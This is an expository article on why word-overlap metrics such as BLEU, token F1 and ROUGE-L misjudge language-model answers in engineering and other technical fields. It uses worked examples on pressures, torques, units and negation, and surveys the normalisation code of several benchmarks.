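# Why BLEU and F1 Scores Mislead When Evaluating Language Models on Specialised Technical Domains

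## What BLEU and F1 compute and what they were made for

BLEU and F1 are automatic scores for the output of language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a question or instruction. In most tests of written answers, someone prepares a good answer in advance, the model writes its own, and a short program counts the words the two share. The program is very cheap to run and needs no expert, so researchers have applied it to everything from translation to engineering advice. In a specialised technical field the count can mislead badly, because one wrong digit or unit may make an answer useless.

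Suppose a maintenance engineer asks at what pressure the relief valve on a compressed-air tank must open. The prepared answer is "The relief valve must open at 10 bar gauge", where "gauge" means pressure above that of the surrounding air. One model replies "the relief valve must open at 100 bar gauge", and another replies "set it to lift at 1 MPa above atmospheric pressure". BLEU gives the first reply 0.66 out of 1 and the second 0, even though the second is right, because 1 MPa is 10 bar and a valve "lifts" when it opens. The first reply would keep the valve shut until the pressure reached ten times the limit, by which time the tank may have burst.

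### BLEU, step by step

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", compares the model's answer with a prepared one, called the reference answer. It does this using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "relief valve" is a 2-gram and "the relief valve" is a 3-gram. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates a precision, which is the share of the n-grams in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer.

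Eight of the nine words in the 100-bar reply match. Two of its eight 2-grams contain "100" and don't match, so the 2-gram precision is 6/8. Three of its seven 3-grams and three of its six 4-grams also don't match, so those precisions are 4/7 and 3/6.

BLEU clips its counts so that repetition doesn't inflate the score. It counts a word or phrase as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference. If "valve" appears once in the reference, the answer "valve valve valve valve" has a one-word precision of 1/4. Without clipping, its precision would be 1, since every word in the answer occurs in the reference.

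The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For the 100-bar reply, this gives 0.66. If any precision is zero, the geometric mean is also zero. The correct reply therefore scores zero, since it shares the word "at" with the reference but no pair of consecutive words.

One more correction deals with length. Precision depends only on what the model did write, so a model could gain by stopping early. "The relief valve must open" has perfect precision at all four lengths and contains no pressure. BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which is 1 for an answer at least as long as the reference and shrinks below that. The whole formula is

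$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

where *p*ₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, each weight *w*ₙ is 1/4, *c* is the length of the model's answer and *r* that of the reference. For the five-word fragment the penalty is e^(1−9/5), or 0.45, and that is also its BLEU score. So an answer with no number in it still beats the correct one by a wide margin. (Many papers print BLEU as a percentage, so 0.45 and 45 are the same score.)

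Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. They meant it for comparing translation systems over a whole collection of test sentences. BLEU adds up the matches across the collection before dividing, so one sentence without a matching 4-gram does not reduce the score to zero. This suits translation because every system has to convey the content of the same source sentences, and over a large test set the system whose wording is consistently closer to a professional's is probably the better one. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers validated each score, lists BLEU's first validation as a correlation with human judgement of whole systems on Chinese–English translation. That validation does not justify treating the BLEU score of a single answer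 as a measure of that answer's quality.

Papineni's team also designed BLEU for several reference translations per sentence, with credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them, but most tests have only one. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, still recommend several varied references for every question, and this does help. Suppose the references for the relief valve question also included "Set the valve to lift at 1 MPa above atmospheric". The correct reply's score would rise from 0 to 0.66, the same score as the reply that is wrong by a factor of ten.

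### Two scores called F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of two quantities, precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so F1 is high only when both are high. The items counted to compute precision and recall depend on the task, and "F1" here refers to two quite different scores.

Token F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference, regardless of order. It combines precision, which is the number of shared words divided by the length of the answer, and recall, which is the same number divided by the length of the reference. Before counting, the usual program lowercases both texts and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". After that, the 100-bar reply shares seven of its eight words with the eight-word reference, for a token F1 of 0.88.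 The correct reply shares one of its ten words and gets 0.11.

This score became familiar through *SQuAD*, a reading test for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions and answers on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer was a span, a piece of text copied from the passage, such as "gravity" or "within a cloud". The team chose spans partly because they are "easier to evaluate than free-form answers". For each test question, they gathered at least two more answers from other people, and a model's score is its best match with any of these answers, including the original.

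Token F1 is a sensible measure in that setting. Everyone copies from the same passage, so two people who have found the right place can differ only in where their answers start and end. A model that answers "cloud" where the reference has "within a cloud" gets 0.67, which seems fair. People taking the test matched a reference exactly only 77.0% of the time, but their token F1 was 86.8% because it gives partial credit when answers differ in such harmless ways. The method has hardly changed in ten years. *BOS Summary* (2026) applies it to QuAC, a test in which the questions form a dialogue, and adds a rule for questions that have no answer. An engineer's question usually comes without a passage to copy from, so a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

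Classification F1 has nothing to do with wording. It applies where the output is a label or a list of items. Suppose a model sorts 100 inspection reports by whether they describe corrosion. Twenty of them do; the model flags 25, and 15 of those flags are correct. Precision is 15/25, recall is 15/20, and F1 is 0.67. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the formula becomes

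$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An F1 score of 0.67 can therefore mean that a model wrote "cloud" for "within a cloud", or that it missed a quarter of the corroded parts and raised ten false alarms. Readers need to know which kind of F1 a results table reports before they can interpret the score.

### ROUGE-L, exact match and embedding similarity

Three other scores turn up beside these so often that they need a short introduction.

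ROUGE is a family of scores for automatic summaries, dating from 2004. ROUGE-L, the most relevant one here, finds the longest sequence of words that the model's output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *StatLLM* (2025), which uses ROUGE to grade statistical programs written by language models, defines recall as the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision as the same length divided by the length of the output. The usual F1 formula combines the two. The 100-bar reply keeps eight of nine words in order and scores 0.89.

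Exact match is the strictest of these metrics. It scores 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, but definitions of "identical" vary. SQuAD normalises the texts before comparing them, whereas *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) requires them to match character by character.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning rather than exact wording. A neural network turns each text into numerical representations, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings should receive similar numbers. In *BERTScore* (2019), the best-known version, each word's embedding depends on the words around it. The program pairs each word of the reference with its closest counterpart in the answer to get a recall, does the reverse to get a precision, and combines the two into its own F1. "Lift" in an answer can therefore earn credit when the reference has "open".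 The weakness is that similarity in meaning is a loose notion, and Oliva and colleagues point out that a sentence and its negation may be scored as similar.

### What a technical answer must have

*NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of models on nuclear engineering, names factual recall, precise quantitative reasoning and a clear understanding of the field's concepts as what a reliable response takes. Those are abilities of the answerer. For somebody who has to act on the answer, the requirements are more concrete:

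- The values are correct, and so are their units.
- The answer uses the right technical term. A check valve stops backflow and protects nothing from overpressure, however similar the name.
- It states every condition that applies. "10 bar" without "gauge" leaves open whether the figure includes atmospheric pressure, a difference of about one bar.
- It serves the decision at hand. Here somebody is going to turn an adjusting screw on a valve and then fill the tank.

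The table shows the three overlap scores, which count shared words or word sequences, for five answers about the relief valve. Exact match is 0 for all five.

| Model's answer | Fault | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relief valve must open at 10 bar. | "gauge" missing | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The check valve must open at 10 bar gauge. | wrong device | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
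| The relief valve must open at 100 bar gauge. | ten times too high | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The relief valve must open. | no value | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Set it to lift at 1 MPa above atmospheric pressure. | none | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A wrong value counts only as one unmatched word. Replacing "must" with "should" would lower token F1 and ROUGE-L by the same amount. BLEU gives the wrong device 0.75 and the wrong pressure 0.66, but this gap comes from the position of the words, not the seriousness of the errors. "Check" is near the start of the sentence, so fewer 3-grams and 4-grams include it than include "100", which is further in. None of these methods, including embedding similarity, converts megapascals to bar.

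The metrics handle terms somewhat better. If the field has one accepted name for a thing and the reference uses it, an answer without that name loses credit. Rudd and colleagues recommend ROUGE for questions whose reference contains several key terms that any good answer must include. A missing condition lowers recall in token F1 and ROUGE-L in proportion to its number of words, which can be just one. BLEU doesn't measure recall, so an omission lowers the score only through the brevity penalty, which a few extra words elsewhere in the answer would cancel.

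None of these metrics can measure whether an answer is fit for the decision, because they compare only two pieces of text and don't take account of the question or the tank. Classification F1 comes closest when the output is itself the decision. If a model only has to label a design as compliant or not, counting correct labels at least measures whether its decisions are right.

### How common the scores still are

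According to Reiter's short history of the field, *NLG Evaluation* (2026), machine translation papers were expected to report BLEU by 2010, and summarisation papers ROUGE. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and checked a sample by hand. They analysed the 3,334 papers on the most common text-generation tasks and found that about 95% still used automatic scores of some kind. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers, 2.6 times the rate in papers on other tasks, which implies that roughly three in ten of those papers also reported it. Question-answering papers relied heavily on exact matching.

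They also checked 50 of the papers for a statement of what each score was supposed to measure, and found one for BLEU in 12% of cases. Their tally of score names has 1,548 entries for F1, but it combines plain "F1" with variants that can only be classification scores, so we can't tell from it how often F1 measured shared words.

Yang and colleagues excluded code generation and other tasks whose output can be checked by running it, and they did not look at engineering journals. The evidence for technical work is more scattered, but it supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a literature review, found that BLEU, ROUGE and the related score METEOR were prevalent for generated text such as code summaries and commit messages. It also found classification F1 among the usual choices for labelling tasks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies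 in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes BLEU as widely adopted for generated code but calls its validity there "debatable". *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and lists over-reliance on accuracy and BLEU among the field's problems.

Researchers often keep using these scores because earlier papers did. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* adopts BLEU and exact match "following the previous code review comment generation work", and *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) likewise follows an earlier paper in using BLEU and BERTScore as "the standard assessment of response quality", alongside a language model as judge. Using the same metrics lets readers compare new results with old ones. The scores are also quick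 to compute and repeatable, since the same two texts and settings always give the same number, while a panel of engineers may not. Yang and colleagues add that older datasets typically hold a single reference answer per question, which makes an overlap score the obvious thing to compute. They call the whole pattern "metric inertia".

Many people who report these scores don't trust them. *MCERF* (2026), which covers questions about engineering rules and documents, includes BLEU and ROUGE-L "for completeness" but cautions against using them as primary criteria. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which covers explanations drawn from software records, considered overlap scores and BERTScore but dropped them, partly because they failed to catch errors such as a file limit of "500MB" in place of "50MB". *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026),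 which covers advice for open-source software projects, calls its four similarity scores "only a weak proxy" for quality, since good advice can be worded in many ways. Yet it also cites thresholds from earlier studies, under which BLEU and ROUGE-L scores above 0.4 indicate very good performance. The 100-bar answer and the answer with no pressure in it both exceed these thresholds.

In *Research on intelligent generation of structural demolition suggestions based on multi-model collaboration*, Yang and Wu (2025) fine-tuned four language models on material about demolishing steel structures. A fifth, larger model wrote the reference answers, which were then cleaned by hand, so BLEU measured resemblance to another model's prose. The four models' BLEU scores were nearly the same, between 27.4% and 29.1%. Yang and Wu then gave them 30 multiple-choice questions on the subject. The model with the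 highest BLEU score got 22 right, the model 0.1 percentage points behind it got 29, and the other two got 19 and 20. The test was small, and choosing an option is a different skill from writing advice, but a gap of seven questions is hard to attribute to luck alone, and the BLEU scores did not reflect it. Yang and Wu used accuracy for the rest of the project and built their system on the model that got 29 right.

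## Scoring short answers: numbers, units, negation and technical terms

Suppose the reference answer is an instruction from a maintenance manual, "Tighten the M8 flange bolts to 25 Nm in a cross pattern", and a model repeats it but writes "52 Nm" (newton metres, a unit of torque). The model's answer has a token F1 of 0.90, but a fitter who follows it applies about twice the correct torque and may stretch or snap the bolts.

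### One wrong number, step by step

Token F1 first drops "the" and "a", which leaves ten words in each text. Nine of them match, so precision, recall and their harmonic mean are all 9/10. In general, an answer that is as long as the reference and has one wrong word scores (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of words. The penalty for a wrong number therefore shrinks as the answer gets longer. "52" against "25" scores 0, "52 Nm" against "25 Nm" scores 0.50, and a fifty-word answer with one wrong number still scores 0.98.

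BLEU keeps all twelve words. The wrong number is the seventh, and it spoils every n-gram that includes it:

| Length of n-gram | Number in the answer | Number containing "52" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 9/11 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7/10 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 5/9 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.29, and its fourth root is 0.73. The answer is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

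The correct reply "25 Nm, applied crosswise" has four words, two of which occur in the reference. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/10 and token F1 is 0.29. BLEU counts the comma as a separate word, so two of five words match. One of the four 2-grams also matches ("25 Nm"), but none of the 3-grams does, so the score is 0. Some programs avoid such zeros by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts. Adding one to the counts for 2-grams and longer raises the score to 0.08, and most of the remaining loss comes from the brevity penalty.

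Token F1 can penalise a correct answer even when it is a full sentence rather than a terse reply. "Torque the M8 flange bolts to 25 Nm, working crosswise" is correct but scores only 0.63. A model that copied the manual's phrasing but got every torque wrong would score well above that.

As with the relief valve, the BLEU score also depends on the position of the error. Suppose the manual had put the torque last: "Tighten the M8 flange bolts in a cross pattern to 25 Nm". Writing "52" now spoils only two n-grams of each length above one, and BLEU rises from 0.73 to 0.83. If the model gets the number right and the final word wrong, writing "25 kNm", only one n-gram of each length is lost:

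$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{8}{12}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.90$$

A kilonewton metre is a thousand newton metres, so an error by a factor of a thousand scores better than one by a factor of two, only because English puts the unit after the number.

### A missing "not" and a neighbouring term

Suppose the reference answer is "The valve must not be opened under pressure", which has seven words after normalisation. A model that omits only "not" has a precision of 1, a recall of 6/7 and a token F1 of 0.92. Its BLEU score is lower, at 0.52, because the missing word is in the middle of a short sentence and the answer is one word too short. This unsafe answer still scores far higher than the safe paraphrase "Release the pressure before opening the valve", which has a token F1 of 0.33 and a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no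 3-gram with the reference.

Technical terms that share a word cause the same problem. Yield strength is the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently, while tensile strength is the highest stress it can carry before it breaks. Ordinary structural steel yields at about 250 MPa and has a tensile strength above 400 MPa, so confusing the two would badly mislead a designer. Against the reference "yield strength 250 MPa", the wrong answer "tensile strength 250 MPa" gets a token F1 of 0.75, and the correct "It yields at 250 MPa" gets 0.44. BLEU is 0 for both because neither answer contains the reference's only 4-gram.

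Some of the most important words in a technical text are easily mistaken for filler. In most technical standards, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a standard contains the sentence "The guard shall be in place before start-up", an inspector can fail a machine that runs without the guard. If the word is "should", the manufacturer may have a good reason to do otherwise. Replacing "shall" with "should" in that sentence gives a token F1 of 0.86. Replacing it with "must" gives the same score, although that change would usually be harmless in a plain-language summary.

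### What normalisation does to numbers and units

In these examples the program counted the wrong word as a mismatch, but normalisation often erases the difference before the program compares the answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has a copy of the official SQuAD scoring script. The script's normalisation function lowercases the text, drops articles and deletes every punctuation mark on a standard English keyboard.

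The script removes punctuation, including hyphens and decimal points, so "-40" becomes "40" and "1.5" becomes "15". Lowercasing removes the distinction between megawatts (MW) and milliwatts (mW), which differ by a factor of a billion, and between newton metres (Nm) and nanometres (nm). An answer of "5 A", for five amperes, loses its unit because the script removes "a" as an article. Exact match, the strictest of the scores, uses the same function, so "15 bar" is marked correct when the reference is "1.5 bar".

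None of this did much harm in SQuAD, because a model that found the right figure would normally copy it from the passage in the same form, and few wrong answers would differ from the right one only by a decimal point. It causes problems when people reuse the script to score calculated or freely written values.

Other scripts cause different errors. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, has a version of the script for TriviaQA, a test made of trivia questions. It replaces punctuation with a space instead of deleting it, so "1.5" becomes two words, "1" and "5", and "56,000" becomes "56" and "000". The table shows the token F1 under each set of rules.

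| Reference | Answer | Is the answer right? | SQuAD rules | TriviaQA rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -40 | 40 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 15 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1e-3 | 1e3 | no | 1 | 0 |
| <5 | >5 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 5 MW | 5 mW | no | 1 | 1 |
| 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 25 Nm | 25 N·m | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -40 | −40 (printed minus sign) | yes | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a model that writes −40 with a proper minus sign scores 0, and one that omits the sign scores 1. This is because both scripts remove the keyboard hyphen but not the minus sign used in typeset text, which is a different character.

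Some scorers treat numbers more carefully. According to its *Results Format Overview*, the scorer for VQA, a test of questions about images, keeps decimal points, joins "100,978" into one number and converts number words to digits. It still replaces other punctuation with spaces, which would remove a minus sign. In the code on Hugging Face, the scorer for GAIA, a test of AI assistants, strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then converts what remains to a number. This preserves the sign and the decimal point, but "5%" and "$5" become equal, and the conversion fails if the answer still contains "Nm". Two published results with the same label, such as "token F1" or "exact match", can therefore differ because of a few lines of scoring code that neither paper prints.

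### Errors found in real answers

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogued such errors in the output of an AI agent that searches the web for answers. They compared token F1 with the verdicts of an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer, on 1,176 questions. The judge's task was easy because the reference answers were short, and the team found strong agreement when they checked 100 of its verdicts by hand.

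Several correct answers had a token F1 of 0:

- "56,000" for a population given as "56000"
- "1,472 kilometres" for "1472 km"
- "Second" for "2"
- "TC0" for "TC⁰", the name of a class of problems in computer science.

Wrong answers scored high when they shared most of their words with the reference. "June 3, 1943" got 0.67 against "2 June 1943", and "June 16, 1909" got 0.67 against "June 16, 1911". In one mathematics question, the reference was 2ℤ, the set of even integers, and the agent answered ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, which has only two elements. The answer scored 1.00 because both expressions consist of the same symbols and token F1 ignores their order.

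The zero for "56,000" and the full mark for ℤ₂ are both what one would expect from a program that replaces punctuation with spaces. With SQuAD's script, "56,000" would match, and the two mathematical expressions would score zero because each would become a single, different word. Switching scripts would have fixed these two errors but introduced others, such as the lost decimal points.

The catalogue lists selected examples and doesn't count how often each error occurred, so we can't use it to estimate how far off the average score was. Some entries are also faults in the test itself. In one, the reference was the letter "D", from a multiple-choice list, while the agent gave the number 4. Most of the questions tested general knowledge rather than engineering. But technical answers are full of dates, quantities and formulas, and the rules that caused the errors work the same way in every field.

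### One quantity, several notations

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) measured how much a scoring program's reading of numbers can distort a result. The study generated 3,600 arithmetic word problems with exactly known answers and restated their quantities in equivalent forms, for example 8230 as 8.23 × 10³ or 2 m as 200 cm. Five openly available language models answered the resulting 8,600 prompts. Each answer had to end with a line giving a number and a unit, which a program read and compared with the correct value.

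The scoring program had two versions. The strict one accepted integers, decimals, fractions and computer notation such as "1.494e4", but not the ordinary "1.494 × 10^4", a restriction the instructions hadn't mentioned. Atta-Duncan then audited the rejected answers by applying a few fixed rewriting rules, mainly to convert ordinary notation into computer notation, and running the answers through the same program again.

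On the 1,000 problems with scientific notation, the strict version marked between 0.5% and 34.7% of answers correct, depending on the model. After the audit, the range was 88.6% to 99.6%. Mistral Small 4 changed the most, from 5 correct answers to 996. The strict results alone would have suggested that it couldn't add large numbers. For two of the other models, many of the remaining failures were answers that hit the length limit.

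Some answers were still wrong after the audit. When the problems gave quantities in smaller units, such as centimetres, but required the answer in metres, Mistral Small 4 got only 69.9% right, compared with 98.0% for the same problems in the original units. Of the 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the task is to find their total length in metres. The model correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but gave its final answer as "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

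This wrong answer is readable, so better parsing only makes it easier to accept as a valid reply. The program marked it wrong because it compared values. Token F1 would have given it 0.50 for the matching word "meters". A correct "1.494 x 10^4 liters" would have scored only 0.33 against the reference "14940 liters", because SQuAD's rules turn it into "1494 x 104 liters", so F1 would have ranked the wrong answer above the correct one.

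The problems were synthetic, built from six templates, and almost all the power-of-ten errors came from two of them. All five models ran in compressed versions, and stronger systems may make such mistakes less often. The size of the gap between strict and audited scoring is therefore specific to this test, but Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports a similar gap on a much larger scale. The company had replaced the answer-reading program behind its public ranking of models on hard mathematics problems. The old program had rejected 0.333333 where the reference was 1/3, and couldn't read "100%" at all. Re-scoring all 3,751 models raised the average by 4.66 percentage points and reshuffled the top twenty. The DeepSeek models nearly tripled their scores, because they usually gave their final answers in a boxed format that the old program couldn't read.

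### Making F1 check the numbers

The simplest fix is to give no credit when the number is wrong. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this rule for a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and about two thirds of whose answers are numbers. It uses SQuAD's token F1 but sets the score to 0 whenever the numbers in the answer and the reference don't match. Under this rule, the 52 Nm answer drops from 0.90 to 0, but the correct "25 Nm, applied crosswise" stays at 0.29 because the rule can only lower a score.

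DROP also avoids the problem of units. Its question writers could give a number as the answer only if the question named the unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?". An engineering test can do the same. If the question asks for the torque in newton metres, the reference can be just "25", with no other words that could earn partial credit.

*TAT-QA* (2021), a test built from 182 company financial reports, found that DROP's scoring program ignored minus signs. For a question about how a percentage changed from 2018 to 2019, the correct calculation is 39% − 20%, but a model computed 20% − 39%, which turned a rise into a fall of the same size. Without the sign, the two results are identical. TAT-QA keeps the sign and requires the number multiplied by its scale, such as thousand or million, to equal the reference exactly, so a share price of 0.22 doesn't match "0.22 million".

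The test's own results show the effect. On questions that required arithmetic, the TAT-QA team's model scored 42.5% on both exact match and F1, so no answer got partial credit. On questions whose answer was a piece of text from the report, it scored 45.2% on exact match and 70.6% on F1.

The code differs slightly from the rule in the paper. The scoring file, *tatqa_metric.py*, disables DROP's number check with the comment "no need to match number in tatqa". Instead, it sets F1 equal to exact match only when the answer is the result of arithmetic or a count, so a text answer with a wrong year can still get partial credit. It also rounds every number to two decimal places before applying the scale. That suits money, but bearing clearances of 0.012 mm and 0.008 mm both become 0.01 and count as equal.

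The disabled check, which is still in the file, passes an answer if at least one number in it also occurs in the reference. If the reference is "Tighten all 8 bolts to 25 Nm", the answer "Tighten all 8 bolts to 52 Nm" passes because of the 8, and its F1 is 0.86. The check also passes any answer when the reference contains no number, including one with an invented torque. A stricter version would have to match each value to the quantity it describes.

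Even a sensible scoring rule can fail in use. In late 2023, most models on Hugging Face's public ranking were scoring below 10 out of 100 on DROP, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* article on the test traced this to two faults. First, many models wrote the correct number, started a new line and kept writing. The scoring program failed to separate the number from the next word, so it left "10" unchanged but converted the 10 in the reference to "10.0", and the two no longer matched. Second, the ranking software stopped each answer at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12. None of the five models that the team examined in detail had a correct result on any question with a decimal answer. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

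### Tolerance bands and unit conversion

Exact equality is too strict for most measured or calculated values. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts as a check, one of Mistral's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925. An exact comparison would accept at most one of them, although no engineer would care about the difference. The usual remedy is to accept an answer *x* if it lies close enough to the reference value *r*:

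$$|x - r| \le \max(a,\; b\,|r|)$$

Here *b* is a relative tolerance, such as 0.05 for 5%, and *a* is an absolute tolerance, needed when *r* is zero or close to it. With *b* at 0.05, the torque answer passes if it is between 23.75 and 26.25 Nm.

The tolerance for a numerical answer has to come from the task, and a single tolerance for a whole test will be wrong for some questions. Part numbers, bolt sizes and counts need an exact match. A safety limit may allow deviation in one direction only. A relief valve that opens slightly early is a nuisance, but one that opens slightly late may let the pressure exceed the tank's rating. For temperatures, a relative tolerance also depends on the scale. Five per cent of 20 °C is one degree, but five per cent of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is nearly fifteen degrees.

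The program should convert values to a common unit before comparing them. Atta-Duncan's program does this with a list of accepted units and exact conversion factors, so it would have accepted "3630 centimeters" and did reject "3630 meters". Converting units would also have given credit to the correct relief valve answer, 1 MPa for 10 bar, which BLEU scored at 0. The program must convert units before lowercasing any text, because lowercasing makes MW and mW identical.

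Converting units can also introduce errors. A temperature of 10 °C is 283 K, but a temperature rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K, so the program has to distinguish temperatures from temperature changes. A newton metre has the same base units as a joule, the unit of energy, so a converter that checks only dimensions would accept "25 J" as a torque. The program also has to find the right number before converting it, which is harder when the answer also mentions M8 bolts, a 13 mm spanner and step 4 of the procedure.

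A value check also misses errors in the rest of the answer. If the reference specifies 25 Nm in a cross pattern, "25 Nm, working clockwise around the flange" passes, even though tightening the bolts in sequence may leave the joint uneven. The evaluator needs a separate check for the pattern.

### Giving rare words more weight

An older idea is to keep counting words but give more weight to the informative ones. It goes back to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which built its own version of BLEU for government translation research and changed how it handled numbers. According to NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001), BLEU's original program split "$1,234.56" into six words, and NIST's kept it as one. Splitting gives partial credit for wrong figures. If "1.5" becomes "1", "." and "5", then 1.7 matches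 two of its three parts.

The other change was the weighting. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, gives each n-gram a weight that depends on how often it occurs in the reference texts:

$$\text{Info}(w_1 \dots w_n) = \log_2 \frac{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_{n-1})}{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_n)}$$

NIST weights a single word by the base-2 logarithm of the total number of words in the references divided by the number of times that word occurs. If the references contain 1,024 words and "the" occurs 64 times, its weight is log₂(1024/64), or 4. A number that occurs once has a weight of 10. NIST adds up the weights of the matching n-grams and uses an arithmetic mean instead of BLEU's geometric mean, so having no matching 4-grams doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

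Giving rare words more weight helped in scoring translations. Doddington found that the NIST score agreed better than BLEU with human ratings of how fully a translation conveyed the meaning, on all four collections tested. Babych (2004) found that weighted recall predicted such ratings much better than unweighted recall. Both results concern translation, where rare words tend to be the names and content words that a translator must get right.

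Nearly every word in a technical instruction is rare. Suppose that "to" and "in" each occur 32 times in those 1,024 words, for a weight of 5, and that the other eight words of the torque instruction occur once each, for a weight of 10. The weights total 90, and the matching words in the 52 Nm answer account for 80, so its weighted recall is 0.89, compared with 0.90 without the weights. Replacing "flange" with "joint" would lower weighted recall by exactly as much as doubling the torque.

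The weighting works less well for longer n-grams. If "25" occurs once in the references and "Nm" follows it, the weight of "25 Nm" is log₂(1/1), which is zero. In Doddington's results, weighting improved the scores for single words, made little difference for pairs and made the scores worse for longer n-grams, probably because the reference texts were too small to give good estimates. Counts from a large collection of engineering documents would be more reliable, but they would not help with negation, because "not" is common in any large collection and would always have a low weight.

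## Scoring written explanations: overlap against correctness and expert ratings

A program can check a torque value by comparing two numbers. But much technical work calls for longer answers, such as an explanation of why a design breaks a rule, and two engineers who agree completely would still word it differently. To test how useful overlap scores are for such answers, researchers have to compare them with a measure that depends on correctness. Some have used the yes/no verdict accompanying the explanation, and others have used expert ratings or error counts.

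### A test on race-car rules

In the Formula SAE competition, student teams design, build and race a car under a 140-page rulebook. *DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) combines the rulebook with drawings and test data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team to test language models that accept images. The published version has 1,449 questions. Nearly 1,200 ask the model to quote a numbered rule word for word. The rest ask it to list the rules on a topic, recognise parts in a drawing, or decide whether a design complies with a rule.

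Token F1 suits the quoting questions because each has only one correct wording, as in SQuAD. A rule picked at random scored 0.08 on average, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 0.88 with the whole rulebook in its prompt. A wrong digit in a quoted rule would still lower the score only slightly, as with the torque instruction.

The compliance questions are closer to an engineer's daily work. For each of 20 rules about dimensions, the team made three drawings. Two had printed dimensions, and one of these complied with the rule while the other broke it. The third complied but had only a scale bar, from which the model had to work out the sizes. The team used each drawing in two questions, one of which highlighted the relevant parts, for a total of 120. Another 16 questions concern functional performance, for example whether the material of a simulated part can bear the stress on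 it.

In both groups the model had to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no. Doris and colleagues scored the verdict by accuracy and the explanation by its overlap with a reference explanation. For the dimension questions, they wrote references only where the drawing had printed dimensions. Each question had one reference, and the team reviewed it only far enough to confirm that it supported the right verdict. Ordinary BLEU, which needs matching four-word sequences, was always near zero. They therefore used BLEU-2, which stops at two-word sequences:

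$$\text{BLEU-2} = BP \cdot \sqrt{p_1\, p_2}$$

They also reported ROUGE-L and an embedding similarity, following the example of an earlier test on school science.

### Equal overlap, unequal verdicts

*MCERF* tested newer models on the same questions in 2026. Its system searches the rulebook as page images, which preserves tables and layout, and passes the best matches to a language model. In the Vision2Text variant, a model first describes the drawing in words, and the reasoning step then uses both the description and the image. The table shows results from both studies on the dimension questions. "Retrieval" means the model received selected passages or pages instead of the whole rulebook.

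| Model | Correct verdicts | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole rulebook | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, Vision2Text | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini, extended reasoning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.0, simple retrieval | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus, simple retrieval | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
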